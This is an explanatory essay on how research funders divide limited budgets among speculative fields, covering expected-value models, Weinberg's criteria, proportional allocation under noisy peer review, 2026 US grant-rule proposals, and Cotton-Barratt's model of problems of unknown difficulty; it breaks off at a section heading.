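# How to divide a limited research budget among speculative fields of unknown value

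## What is the funder deciding, and why is it hard?

Research funders mostly pay in advance for work whose results nobody can specify. Much of the money comes from government agencies, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some comes from private foundations. Scientists could always use more money than these funders have, so each funder must divide a fixed budget among fields. Here, a *field* is a body of research problems that a funder treats as one line in its budget. How to divide the budget is a question in both decision theory, the study of choice when consequences are uncertain, and the economics of science. The choice is hardest for speculative fields, where nobody knows how difficult the problems are or what a solution would be worth.

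*Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets out how UKRI, Britain's largest public funder of research, will divide £38.6 billion over the four financial years from 2026 to 2030. Curiosity-driven research gets £14.5 billion. Of the money for government priorities and innovative companies, about £1.58 billion goes to AI, £1.51 billion to life sciences, £1.01 billion to quantum technologies and £643 million to engineering biology. Somebody had to decide to give quantum technologies more than one and a half times as much as engineering biology, and no experiment could have shown whether that ratio was right.

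### The problem in symbols

Call the budget M and number the fields from 1 to n. The funder chooses amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, none of them negative, that add up to M. Each field has a benefit function Bᵢ(xᵢ), which gives the total good that results from spending xᵢ on it. If the fields do not affect one another, the funder wants to maximise

B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + … + Bₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = M.

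If the funder knew these functions and each field had diminishing returns, the solution would be simple. The funder would keep moving money from fields where the last pound does less good to fields where another pound would do more, and stop when no such move helped. The extra benefit from one more unit of money is a field's *marginal value*. If another £1 million would produce £3 million of benefit in battery research and £2 million in soil science, battery research should get it. At the best division, every funded field has the same marginal value. A field with an excellent record can still have a low marginal value if existing grants already pay for its best work.

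In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) applied the same rule to public spending on invention. He wrote that a government should spend until the expected marginal social benefit equals that of the alternative uses of the money, but added that such calculations are even less reliable for research than for public works such as bridges and highways.

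The decision is hard because the benefit functions are unknown. The standard response is to replace each unknown benefit with its *expected value*, the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of producing £50 million of benefit, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5 million. In *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research* (1982), the philosopher Patrick Suppes set out the general version for science budgets. A decision d leads to a consequence d(s) in each possible state of the world s. That consequence has utility U(d(s)), and the state has probability p(s). The rational funder picks the decision with the highest expected utility, E(d) = Σ p(s)U(d(s)).

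Suppes tried this on three lines of Pakistan's research budget for 1966–67: industrial research at 1.92 crores of rupees (a crore is ten million), atomic energy at 1.94 and agriculture at 1.80, or 5.66 in total. He assumed *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of a field's money adds the same amount of expected benefit. Expected benefit is then α log x₁ + β log x₂ + γ log x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts given to the three fields and the weights α, β and γ sum to one. The marginal values are α/x₁, β/x₂ and γ/x₃, and setting them equal gives each field a share of the budget equal to its weight.

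A funder who knows the weights α, β and γ can calculate the best division immediately, so almost all the difficulty is in finding the weights. Suppes didn't have them. He ran the calculation backwards, assuming that the actual division was the best one, and recovered weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Those are the priorities Pakistan's government must have held if it chose rationally by this model, but the exercise gives no reason to think them correct. Suppes thought that measures of each field's output, from counts of papers to contributions to production, might supply independent estimates.

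### Fields, projects and people

A funder must divide money between fields and also choose between projects within each field. Some funders instead choose between scientists and leave the topic open. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, point out that the promise of a line of research is hard to predict and can change, so funding people and equipment may bring longer-lasting benefits than funding particular projects.

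Most of the evidence concerns the choice between projects. Agencies usually make this choice by *peer review*, in which experts in the same or nearby fields score the proposals. Researchers can then compare the scores with what the projects produced, though how well the two match is disputed. There is much less evidence on the choice between fields. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, say that economists know a good deal about how grants affect scientists' careers and very little about how grants steer science. Innovation Growth Lab's rapid evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), likewise describes the way funders set research priorities as "largely unexamined".

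The physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed criteria for comparing whole fields in the 1960s, but agencies often use arithmetic instead. According to *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), the NIH has used a mechanical formula since 1988, and the European Research Council funds each panel in proportion to the sums its applicants request. Agencies do this because panel members would otherwise be tempted to inflate scores to win money for their own field. The proportional rule also gives every field the same success rate, which looks fair.

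This rule has the odd side effect of pushing money toward fields whose reviewers are less reliable, regardless of a field's marginal value. Carnehl and colleagues explain why with a model by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani. Where reviewers' scores are noisy, weak applicants have a reasonable chance, so more of them apply. Their requests raise the field's budget, and the larger budget attracts still more applications. At the opposite extreme, which no real field reaches, evaluation is perfect and everyone can foresee their own result. Those who expect to fail stay away, the budget shrinks with the requests, some of the remaining applicants now expect to fail, and eventually nobody applies.

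### Risk and deep uncertainty

A funder needs probabilities to calculate expected value, but may not have any reliable enough to use. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known or can be estimated, from what is now often called *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can give them with confidence.

*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) illustrates the difference with two proposals. One uses a method that has worked in about 20% of earlier attempts. The other uses a method so new that the reviewer can only guess at 20%. If success would be worth the same in both cases, the proposals have the same expected value, even though only the first estimate is based on experience. Most people prefer the proposal with known odds, but it isn't clear that a funder should, since a cheap test of the new method might show that it works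 far more than 20% of the time.

Sometimes a funder cannot even list the possible outcomes of research. Richard Nelson, whose 1959 article helped to found the economics of research, concedes in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) that he and Kenneth Arrow had been too ready to describe the uncertainties of research with tidy subjective probabilities. In many real cases, he writes, the people involved never imagined the path that events took, let alone put a probability on it.

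Even with good probabilities, a funder would still face *heavy-tailed returns*, where a few very large successes make up most of the total. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations in their samples produced between 48% and 93% of the returns. This makes a field's track record a poor guide to its expected value. If a funder looks at ten random projects, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none are from the top tenth, in which case the funder would badly undervalue the field.

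A funder can also spend money to learn which options are good, which is called *exploration*. *Exploitation* is spending on the option that now looks best. A small grant to test whether a method works at all is exploration, while another round of funding for a proven laboratory is exploitation. Arrow argued for exploring early, because a funder has little reason at the outset to prefer one line of investigation to another and learns more from each completed study. He suggested starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in.

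### What exactly is uncertain

"Risky research" can mean several things, and Franzoni and Stephan distinguish them using the example of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory at the South Pole. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything, so they carry undisturbed information from distant parts of the universe. In 1987 the physicist Francis Halzen proposed detecting them with light sensors sunk deep into the Antarctic ice. At the time, no device had observed a neutrino from outside the solar system.

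A test of a single hypothesis has two possible outcomes, while an exploratory instrument like IceCube has many, including some that nobody is looking for. After finding that its early sensors were in ice too shallow for their purpose, Halzen's team realised that they made an extremely sensitive detector of exploding stars. The drilling also taught glaciologists about the physics of deep ice. The formula above misses such benefits because it assumes that money spent on one field does nothing for the others.

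The chance of success depends both on nature and on the project's method and team. The massive objects that emit neutrinos might collapse too rarely for anyone to catch the signal, but physicists could model that probability from earlier experiments. They had much less to go on in judging whether the method would work. The original proposal assumed clear, bubble-free ice at around 500 metres, but the clear ice was about 1,000 metres deeper. Nobody knew how long each hole would take to drill, and the team had to bring people and equipment to the South Pole to find out. IceCube therefore faced deep uncertainty about the ice as well as a calculable risk that the signal would be too rare. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) dealt with the uncertainty about the ice by exploring first. In 1988 it paid $50,000 for a study of the ice's optical quality, and it gave IceCube its initial funding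 only in 2000.

The funder also doesn't know how much a success would be worth, and this is a more subjective judgment. A reviewer has to imagine what a discovery would make possible in its own field and others, and what it might do for society. Its value also depends on timing, because the second team to reach a result adds less than the first.

For a single outcome these pieces multiply. If there is a 0.5 chance that the phenomenon is there to be found, and a 0.2 chance that the method would detect it, the probability of success is 0.1. An outcome worth 80 on a scale of 100 then has an expected value of 8. A possible by-product adds its own value times its own probability. (Franzoni and Stephan's formula includes an extra term for the case where both occur, but with ordinary probabilities this counts that case twice. Two certain outcomes worth 50 each would score 200.)

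Fields differ in which of these pieces is missing. A Cochrane review, which pools the existing trials of a medical treatment, is practically certain to produce a publishable answer. An archaeological dig at an identified site will turn up something, but nobody can say whether it will matter. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with techniques good enough to guarantee eventual success, but nobody knew whether it would take the planned 15 years. Novelty is not a reliable sign of risk, because old lines of work can be risky too. James Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for cancer immunotherapy after persisting with an old line of work that drug companies had no interest in developing.

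### Why markets give so little guidance

Investors in company shares also face uncertainty, but prices help them. Franzoni and Stephan note that prices in financial markets adjust until riskier assets offer higher returns. Nothing similar happens in science, where a risky project may have a large potential benefit or a trivial one.

Nelson's 1959 article and Arrow gave the classic explanation for the missing market. Arrow offered three reasons why private firms will spend too little on research. One is that research is risky and firms cannot insure themselves against a failed project, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect substitute for insurance.

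The next reason is that inventors cannot capture most of the value they create. Arrow imagines someone who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery, and so does a rival who then tests chemically similar metals. The inventor could not charge all of them under any patent system. Selling the information directly is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

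Finally, knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists. Society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then the firm earns no revenue from it. Charging for it brings in revenue but discourages use.

These difficulties are greatest for basic research, whose main output is an input to other research. In the abstract of *Reflections*, Nelson restates his argument that basic research makes later inventions possible, and that their range is unpredictable but often large. Since he first argued this, economists have learned that some firms do pay for basic research, and Nelson now finds it too simple to treat universities as a remedy for market failure. Azoulay and Li judge that the central claim still holds after these refinements.

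The argument supports spending more in total than markets would, but apart from favouring basic work, it gives a funder dividing a budget no reason to favour one field over another. Estimates of the overall return on research have the same limitation. Innovation Growth Lab cites a calculation by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that $1 of research and development yields about $13.30 in benefits. They compared actual economic growth with growth in an imagined world where innovation had stopped. This average over the whole economy is a good reason to fund research, but it does not help a funder choose between quantum technologies and engineering biology.

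### Why funders learn so slowly

A funder usually does not see the results of its choices soon enough to learn from the bad ones. The NSF supported the discovery of *Thermus aquaticus*, a heat-tolerant bacterium from Yellowstone National Park that biologists described in 1969. Azoulay and Li remark that the discovery could easily have served as an example of wasteful spending until the 1980s, when it became the basis of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard technique for copying DNA.

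The lag also appears in aggregate figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, modelled a large planned increase in US research spending and estimated that its full effect on productivity would come seven or more years after the funding. The delay is longer for foreign economies. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, measure their gain from American public research at 12 years. UKRI's four-year budget will have run out well before either point.

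When the benefits do arrive, it is hard to tell which grant produced them. The leukaemia drug Gleevec drew on decades of NIH-funded studies of cancer genetics, and also on 1980s grants for research on vascular disease. A funder tallying the returns to vascular research would probably not have counted the drug. Counting only the recipients' own patents also misses benefits. In a study of US Department of Energy grants described by Innovation Growth Lab, Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan found that for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more. Tracking citations alone would have missed about half of these spillovers. Benefits also spread abroad, and De Souza and colleagues estimate that the United States receives only about half of the productivity gains from its public non-defence research.

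The funder also seldom learns what it missed by turning a proposal down. Failed projects often go unpublished, and rejected ones may never happen. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* describes a study of NIH peer review that covered 130,000 applications, all of them successful. Such data can show whether higher-scoring grants did better than lower-scoring ones, but not whether the panel rejected a brilliant proposal. Mancuso and Broström's study is one of the few that followed rejected applicants, along with comparable scientists who never applied.

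Azoulay and Li want funders to make such comparisons routinely, for fields as well as scientists. Fields are harder to compare because an agency may have thousands of rejected applicants to follow but only a few dozen fields, all different. A field that never had a budget line may also have no applicants.

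## By what standards can one field be preferred to another?

A funder who cannot rank fields by their records needs another way to compare them. Weinberg made the best-known proposal in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published in 1963), where he looked for a way to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

### Weinberg's five criteria

Weinberg's criteria include two that are internal to a field, whether it is ripe for progress and whether its scientists are competent, and three that are external. Technological merit is how much the research would help achieve a worthwhile practical aim, scientific merit is how much it would help other sciences, and social merit is how much it would contribute to human welfare and values.

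Only people who know a field well can judge the internal criteria. A panel of geneticists can say whether genetics is ready for a large project and who should run it. But this wouldn't show that genetics deserves money more than oceanography, which may be just as ripe and have equally able people. Comparing the two requires asking what each would do for the world outside it, and geneticists have no special knowledge of that. They also have a stake in the answer, since they chose genetics because they find it important, and they and their colleagues would benefit from a larger budget. Weinberg likened the panel system to a trial in which the same people act as judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant.

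His test of scientific merit partly avoids this problem. Other things being equal, he preferred the field that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". Chemists can judge better than particle physicists whether particle physics helps chemistry.

The criteria do not specify how much weight a funder should give each kind of merit. They also measure a field's overall value rather than the value of additional funding, which some charitable funders now try to estimate by considering neglectedness as well as scale and tractability.

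### Is particle physics remote from the rest of science?

Weinberg applied his criteria to high-energy physics, the study of the particles inside atomic nuclei, and rated it poorly because its discoveries seemed to him remote from the rest of physical science. He and Victor Weisskopf argued over this verdict in *Two Open Letters* in June 1964. Neither was neutral, since Weisskopf was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had its own claims on the science budget.

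Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria. He agreed that high-energy physics had little technological merit, at least for the present, and great social merit as a field for international collaboration. But he objected to calling it "remote". Protons and neutrons make up the nuclei of all atoms, so the question of why they are stable concerns every science. Chemists can usually treat the nucleus as a charged point, but nobody thinks physicists should have left it unexplored. Relativity has little bearing on most research either, and Weisskopf thought its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than high-energy physics was receiving.

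Weisskopf also found an inconsistency in Weinberg's argument. Weinberg had conceded that one discovery in the field, parity violation (some particle processes distinguish left from right), mattered greatly to other sciences. Weisskopf replied that other disciplines had almost no practical use for it. He argued that it mattered because it changed how physicists thought about symmetry in nature, and he expected further work on subnuclear particles to change their ideas much more.

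In his reply, Weinberg said that the real question was how fast to push high-energy physics relative to its competitors. He did not object to relativity, because it had cost little to discover. He thought quantum mechanics was a better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, but he could think of few fields, apart perhaps from cosmology, that were waiting for results from high-energy physics. He would also find it at least as intellectually satisfying to learn which protein in the brain stores memories as to learn the results of high-energy physics.

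Weisskopf and Weinberg shared a criterion and most of the facts, but still disagreed. Weisskopf counted a field as illuminating if it changed how scientists understand nature, while Weinberg judged it by what other work it would make possible. Weinberg's version is more useful for dividing a budget, because it is closer to marginal value and people in other fields can help to apply it. But it favours fields whose usefulness is already visible, and the people who would need a speculative field's results may not know it yet. Weinberg admitted that he saw the urgency of quantum mechanics in retrospect.

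Predictions about what a field will contribute to its neighbours can also be wrong. Weisskopf thought subnuclear particles probably explained the enormous energy that astronomers had just observed in the centres of some galaxies. Astronomers now attribute it to matter falling into giant black holes.

### Can a formula settle it?

Suppes tried to bring such arguments into formal decision theory. To find the weights for his model, he considered seven possible grounds for funding research: science for its own sake, the desire to understand the world, higher productivity, new products, the needs of future generations, the cost of the work and the quality of the proposals.

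None of these standards gave Suppes a number for the model. Productivity comes closest, since the average American farm worker fed about five people in 1870 and 48 in 1970, but a funder can't tell from those figures how much credit each science deserves. New products are even harder to quantify, because if a funder could predict them, the research would be unnecessary. Existing budgets are difficult to interpret because some fields cost more than others. In 1970 the US government spent about ten times as much on the physical sciences as on mathematics, which Suppes attributed mostly to the price of experiments.

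Suppes then turned to psychology, where simple formulas often predict better than experts do. In a study by Robyn Dawes, an admissions committee's ratings of 111 graduate students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them. A formula that combined exam scores, college grades and the quality of the student's college did better. Suppes concluded that people are good at picking the relevant factors but bad at combining them.

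He therefore proposed to separate the two tasks. Each judge would score every field on just one of the seven grounds, say from 1 to 7, and scientists would not score their own field. Another group of judges, or a government committee, would decide how much each ground should count. The funder would then multiply each score by its weight and add up the results for each field.

The choice of weights can decide the outcome. Suppose productivity has a weight of 0.6 and understanding 0.4. A field that scores 6 for productivity and 2 for understanding gets 4.4, and a field that scores 3 and 5 gets 3.8. If the committee swaps the weights, the first field gets 3.6 and the second gets 4.2, so the ranking reverses. Weinberg and Weisskopf could both have used this procedure without settling any of their dispute.

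The evidence from psychology is also weaker than it looks when applied to research fields. Dawes could check his formula against what happened to the students, but funders have no comparable record for fields, so they can't tell whether a similar formula would beat a committee's hunch.

Suppes conceded that he had no well-worked-out method for getting from his seven grounds to the general decision model. The model also describes a single person's choice, while groups make science policy. He ended by doubting that formal theory could ever close the gap between general principles and practical allocations.

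### What funders do instead

The simplest alternative is to start from last year's budget. Suppes thought this partly justified, because it would be irrational for a field's share to jump whenever the judges changed. In the US figures he reproduces, federal spending on research roughly tripled between 1960 and 1970, but shares changed little: the life sciences went from about 28% to 27%, and engineering from 32% to 35%. Steady budgets protect laboratories from sudden cuts, but a new field has no past share to build on.

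Politicians can also set each field's share, as with UKRI's separate sums for AI and quantum technologies. Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, give Britain, Australia and the NSF as examples. There, legislators divide the budget between programmes after an annual consultation and a detailed proposal from the agency's directors.

The proportional rule of the NIH and the ERC, which the main Canadian agencies also use, lets the volume of applications decide. If the total budget is M and field i receives aᵢ applications for grants of equal size, its budget is

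xᵢ = M × aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ).

One option is to divide the budget in proportion to applications, so that a field that submits 30% of them gets 30% of the money. This rule needs no judgment about which field matters more, leaves little room for political meddling, and shifts money when scientists move into a new area. But it works well only if the number of applications is some indication of a field's value.

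### How noisy reviewing attracts money

In Adda and Ottaviani's model, each scientist knows the merit θ of their project, the value it would create if funded. Applying takes resources, mostly time, worth c to the scientist. (In a survey Adda and Ottaviani cite, lead researchers in astronomy and psychology spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal.) Winning is worth v, so the scientist applies only if the chance of success is at least c/v.

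The reviewers see θ only through a signal s = θ + σε, where ε is a random error and σ measures how noisy the evaluation is. They fund the proposals with the highest signals until the money runs out.

If a field has a fixed budget of ten grants and applying costs a fifth of what a grant is worth, nobody will apply with less than a 20% chance of winning. If evaluation is perfect, the ten best scientists know they will win and everyone else knows they will lose, so there are ten applications. If reviewers are in effect choosing at random, scientists keep applying until the chance of winning falls to 20%, which happens at fifty applications.

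Real reviewing lies somewhere between, and Adda and Ottaviani prove that more noise always leads to more applications for a given budget. Noise reduces the advantage of strong candidates. If the reviewers adjusted their standard so that the weakest applicant still had a 20% chance, the stronger ones would win less often, and some grants would be left over. To spend the whole budget, the reviewers have to lower the standard further, which attracts people who would not have applied before.

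Suppose the perfectly evaluated field and the random one start with ten grants each, and later rounds divide the twenty grants in proportion to applications. The first field attracts ten applications and the second fifty, so they get 3.3 and 16.7 grants in the next round. They then attract about three and 83 applications, which makes the following split even more uneven. The perfectly evaluated field eventually disappears, although its scientists may be just as good.

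When the difference in noise is less extreme, both fields can survive, but the noisier one gets more applications and money than it would if its evaluation were more precise. Adda and Ottaviani prove that there is a single stable outcome of this kind if very high merit is rare enough, meaning that the distribution of merit has a thinner upper tail than an exponential distribution. If the tail is exactly exponential, the noisiest field gets all the applications and money, however small the difference in noise.

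With a fatter tail there may be several stable outcomes, though in each a field still gains applications as its evaluation becomes noisier. This may be the realistic case, because much of the return on research comes from a few large successes. In 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH an extra $8.97 billion for research grants. When the NIH announced new competitions for most of this money, applications rose so much that the success rate fell. A fat tail would explain this fall, which does not occur in the model without one.

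Reviewers tend to disagree more in fields without shared methods and assumptions. Many speculative fields are probably like this, so the proportional rule may happen to favour speculative work. But it would equally favour a worthless field whose reviewers disagreed as much. If two fields are otherwise alike, the funder should move money toward the one with more accurate reviewing, because it can better tell good projects from bad there. Adda and Ottaviani suggest doing this by making that field's budget depend less on its applications.

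A field's chances also depend on which other fields share its review panel. A field whose proposals are hard to judge tends to lose to one whose proposals are easier to judge. Sensible reviewers with little information give scores near the middle, so most of the top scores go to the easier field. Adda and Ottaviani think this may be why clinical research has had lower success rates than basic research at the NIH, where the two often share panels. A speculative field therefore has good reason to lobby for its own panel.

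### The European evidence

The ERC changed its allocation rule in 2014, which let Adda and Ottaviani test the theory. Until then it had reserved about 39% of its money for the life sciences, 44% for the physical sciences and engineering, and 17% for the social sciences and humanities. Panels competed for applications only within their own domain. From 2015, all 25 panels competed for a single budget. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, and funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

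The ERC's review scores were not available, so the economists measured noise using 40,156 reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway from 2002 to 2021. They used a language model to match each Norwegian proposal to an ERC panel, then calculated how often reviewers of the same proposal agreed. Agreement was highest in mathematics and astronomy and lowest in history and cultural studies. After the reform, a field whose noise was one standard deviation higher received 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more applications. Its budget share was also 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher, or about half a percentage point for a panel with 4% of the money.

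The direction of the result fits the theory, and the panels had not been diverging before the reform. But although there are 25 panels, the estimate in effect compares only three domains. The analysis treats each panel's own noise as constant, so the reform changes only the average noise of its competitors, and that change is identical for every panel in a domain. If social scientists and humanists had more unmet demand for grants for some other reason, such as a lack of alternative funders, letting them compete for the shared budget could have produced much the same result.

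### Who should decide in the United States?

Several bodies divide American research money between fields. Congress sets the agencies' budgets, including one for each NIH institute, and most of the institutes then apply the proportional rule to their panels. Suppes approved of such decentralisation, even though one agency may not know what another is funding.

In May 2026 the White House proposed to give presidential appointees more control over federal grants. The draft rule, the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), covers grants of all kinds, including research grants. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, about 40 grant-making agencies joined in publishing it, and one aim is to make clear that the government's grant rules are binding.

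Under the draft, each agency head would name one or more senior appointees to review every discretionary award before the agency issued it. The appointees or their delegates would have to use "independent judgment" and could not "routinely defer to the recommendations of others". Peer review could continue, but only as advice. Awards would have to advance the President's policy priorities "where applicable", and could not support racial preferences, illegal immigration, the denial that humans have two sexes, or "anti-American values".

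Other provisions are less partisan. Appointees should spread awards among a broad range of recipients, and care more about an institution's rigour than its prestige. They should also fund a mix of research with quick results and research that might lead to a breakthrough in the longer term.

The provisions on reviewing awards could easily change fields' shares of the budget, though they do not assign those shares. If appointees decide that a field does not serve the President's priorities and reject its proposals, its share falls.

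The Office of Management and Budget argues that grant programmes have drifted from the purposes that Congress authorised and the public supports. It cites a Senate committee, which reported in 2024 that 27% of new NSF grants by that year went to diversity initiatives and other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. These figures depend on the committee's view of which projects belonged in that category.

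Weinberg's essay contains a better argument for political direction. If experts cannot judge their own field's claim against those of other fields, somebody else has to, and elected officials at least answer to the people who pay for the research. Whether cancer research matters more than astronomy depends partly on what society values, and scientists have no special authority on that.

But this argument supports political choices between fields, while the draft would have appointees review individual awards. Whether a particular chemist's method will work is an internal question in Weinberg's sense, and other chemists are best able to answer it. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, by anonymous current and former NIH staff, gives an idea of how much expertise this takes. The NIH receives nearly 90,000 applications a year, and more than 25,000 volunteer reviewers each spend dozens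 of hours preparing for a panel meeting. Appointees would see only proposals already selected for funding, and could delegate the work, but they would still have to judge thousands of specialised projects.

The same staff members say that the NIH has already weakened peer review. After the government shutdown in late 2025, panels discussed a third of their applications instead of half, and summarised each discussion in three or four bullet points instead of a full paragraph. The NIH plans to restore the discussions but keep the bullet points. The staff members have an interest in defending their own work, but a thinner record of what reviewers thought does make it easier to overrule them without explanation. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, also warns that the rule would make grant review opaque. The draft would require agencies to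 describe the review process in each call for proposals, but that description would not explain why an appointee rejected a particular application.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and opponents threatened to sue. *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the proposal would violate the law on rulemaking and Americans' constitutional rights.

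Even if the rule is lawful, a field could gain money under one president and lose it under the next before anyone had learned whether the first decision was right. Research often takes longer than a four-year presidential term to pay off, and the draft would also require agencies to tell every recipient that the agency may end a grant at its discretion. Suppes's case for continuity applies here, because only the people judging the field would have changed.

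## How can a field be valued when its difficulty and payoff are unknown?

Whoever divides the budget needs some estimate of what extra money would achieve in each field. In a speculative field, even the cost of success may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Funders can still calculate an expected value if they are willing to guess at rough probabilities, and if not, they can use rules that require only a best case and a worst case.

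### A model of unknown difficulty

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt modeled problems of unknown difficulty in a series of essays on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well. We can't do the same for developing an economical fusion reactor, because we haven't solved any similar problems to compare it with.

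In the model, each problem has a difficulty D, the total spending needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. The funder knows that people have already spent z without success, so D must be larger than z. The funder then picks an upper limit y and estimates the chance p that total spending of y would be enough.

Cotton-Barratt spreads this chance evenly between z and y on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of total spending is equally likely to solve the problem. He does this because someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D has little basis for favouring one part of the range. He suggests, as a rough test for this degree of ignorance, that the funder should see no more than a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X, whatever X is.

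The chance of success by the time total spending reaches t is then

p × ln(t/z) / ln(y/z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose scientists have spent £10 million on a problem, and the funder sees an even chance of solving it by £1 billion. Raising the total from £10 million to £20 million has a 7.5% chance of success (0.5 × ln 2 / ln 100). Raising it from £20 million to £40 million adds another 7.5 percentage points, but costs twice as much.

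The slope of this curve at z gives the chance that one more unit of money solves the problem. Multiplying it by the benefit of a solution, B, gives the marginal value:

pB / (z ln(y/z)).

In the example, the next £1 million has about a 1% chance of solving the problem. If a solution is worth £1 billion, that £1 million has an expected value of about £10 million.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

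The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours were already comparing causes informally by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt noticed that his formula splits into the same factors, with scale as B, neglectedness as 1/z, and tractability as p/ln(y/z). He had not set out to reproduce the informal method, and he thought the match was some evidence for it. The formula also gave a way to quantify tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three.

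The logarithm makes the upper limit y less important than it looks. If y is 100 times z, ln(y/z) is 4.6, and if y is 10,000 times z, it is 9.2. So if the first figure is right and a funder uses the second, the estimate of the field's value only doubles, while overestimating B by the same factor would multiply it by a hundred.

But any error in p carries over in full to the estimated value. A perpetual motion machine would be enormously useful and hardly anyone funds one, but p is practically zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but not with anything close to current spending, so it would be wrong to spread the probability evenly over spending levels from today's total upwards.

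The formula can also overvalue neglected fields. The result rises without limit as z approaches zero, which would make the first pound spent on any new field look extremely valuable. Cotton-Barratt's full model avoids this by starting the range at the lowest spending at which success is plausible, so the funder of a new field also has to estimate that minimum.

### The fusion estimate

Most fields have several funders. For this case, Cotton-Barratt divides by the field's annual spending R instead of the total so far. The value of an extra dollar is then about

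pB / (R ln(y/z)),

where B is the benefit of having the solution one year earlier. For nuclear fusion, he guessed that annual spending was $5 billion, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. This gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

Annual spending appears in the formula because an extra dollar keeps the programme slightly ahead of schedule. If the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, an extra $5 billion brings the solution forward by a year, whenever it comes. Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders' spending grows at a steady rate, so every year has the same chance of success until the total reaches y. Adding up the gains over those years gives the formula.

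A sole funder instead chooses between spending a dollar now and saving it for next year. Total research is the same by the end of next year either way, so the gain lasts only one year, and total spending is the right divisor. If fusion spending had been growing at 5% a year, the total would be about 20 times annual spending, and the gain would be about $1.10 per dollar. The sole funder should compare this with the interest the dollar would earn. At 3% interest, with an even chance of success before total spending grows a thousandfold, spending should continue until the total is a little over twice the yearly benefit.

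Cotton-Barratt thinks his modelling assumptions usually cause errors of no more than a factor of two or three. The guessed inputs can cause much larger errors. If fusion had a 10% chance of success and would be worth $200 billion a year, an extra dollar would produce only 87 cents of benefit. He meant the $22 as a first pass that might justify a more careful calculation, and it is too uncertain to use for anything more.

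### Dividing 100 units

A funder can also use the model to divide a budget. Let B be the value of solving the problem at all, z the past spending on the field, and K = pB/ln(y/z). If the funder adds x, the field's marginal value falls to K/(z + x). The funder should divide the budget so that this marginal value is equal across the funded fields.

Suppose the funder has 100 units for three fields:

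| Field | K | Past spending z | Value of the first new unit | New money x | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | 42 | 142 |
| Growing | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 51 | 71 |
| New | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 7 | 12 |

The common marginal value is the sum of the K values (95) divided by the total funding the fields will have received, past and new (225), or about 0.42. Each field's new total is its K divided by this number, and its share of the new money is that total minus what it has already received.

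As in Suppes's result, each field's share should equal its weight, but here the share is of past and new money together. The established field has the largest K, but it has already received so much that the growing field gets more of the new money. If the funder had only 30 units, the established field would get nothing.

The best division has an expected benefit of about 63 units. An equal split has an expected benefit of about 57, or 90% as much. Each field has diminishing returns, so the funder loses little from a moderately wrong division, at least in this example.

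The calculation treats the whole budget as committed in advance. A funder who can stop after bad early results might instead compare the fields' reservation prices. A field's reservation price is the guaranteed payoff that would be just as good as the chance to investigate it.

### Are returns really logarithmic?

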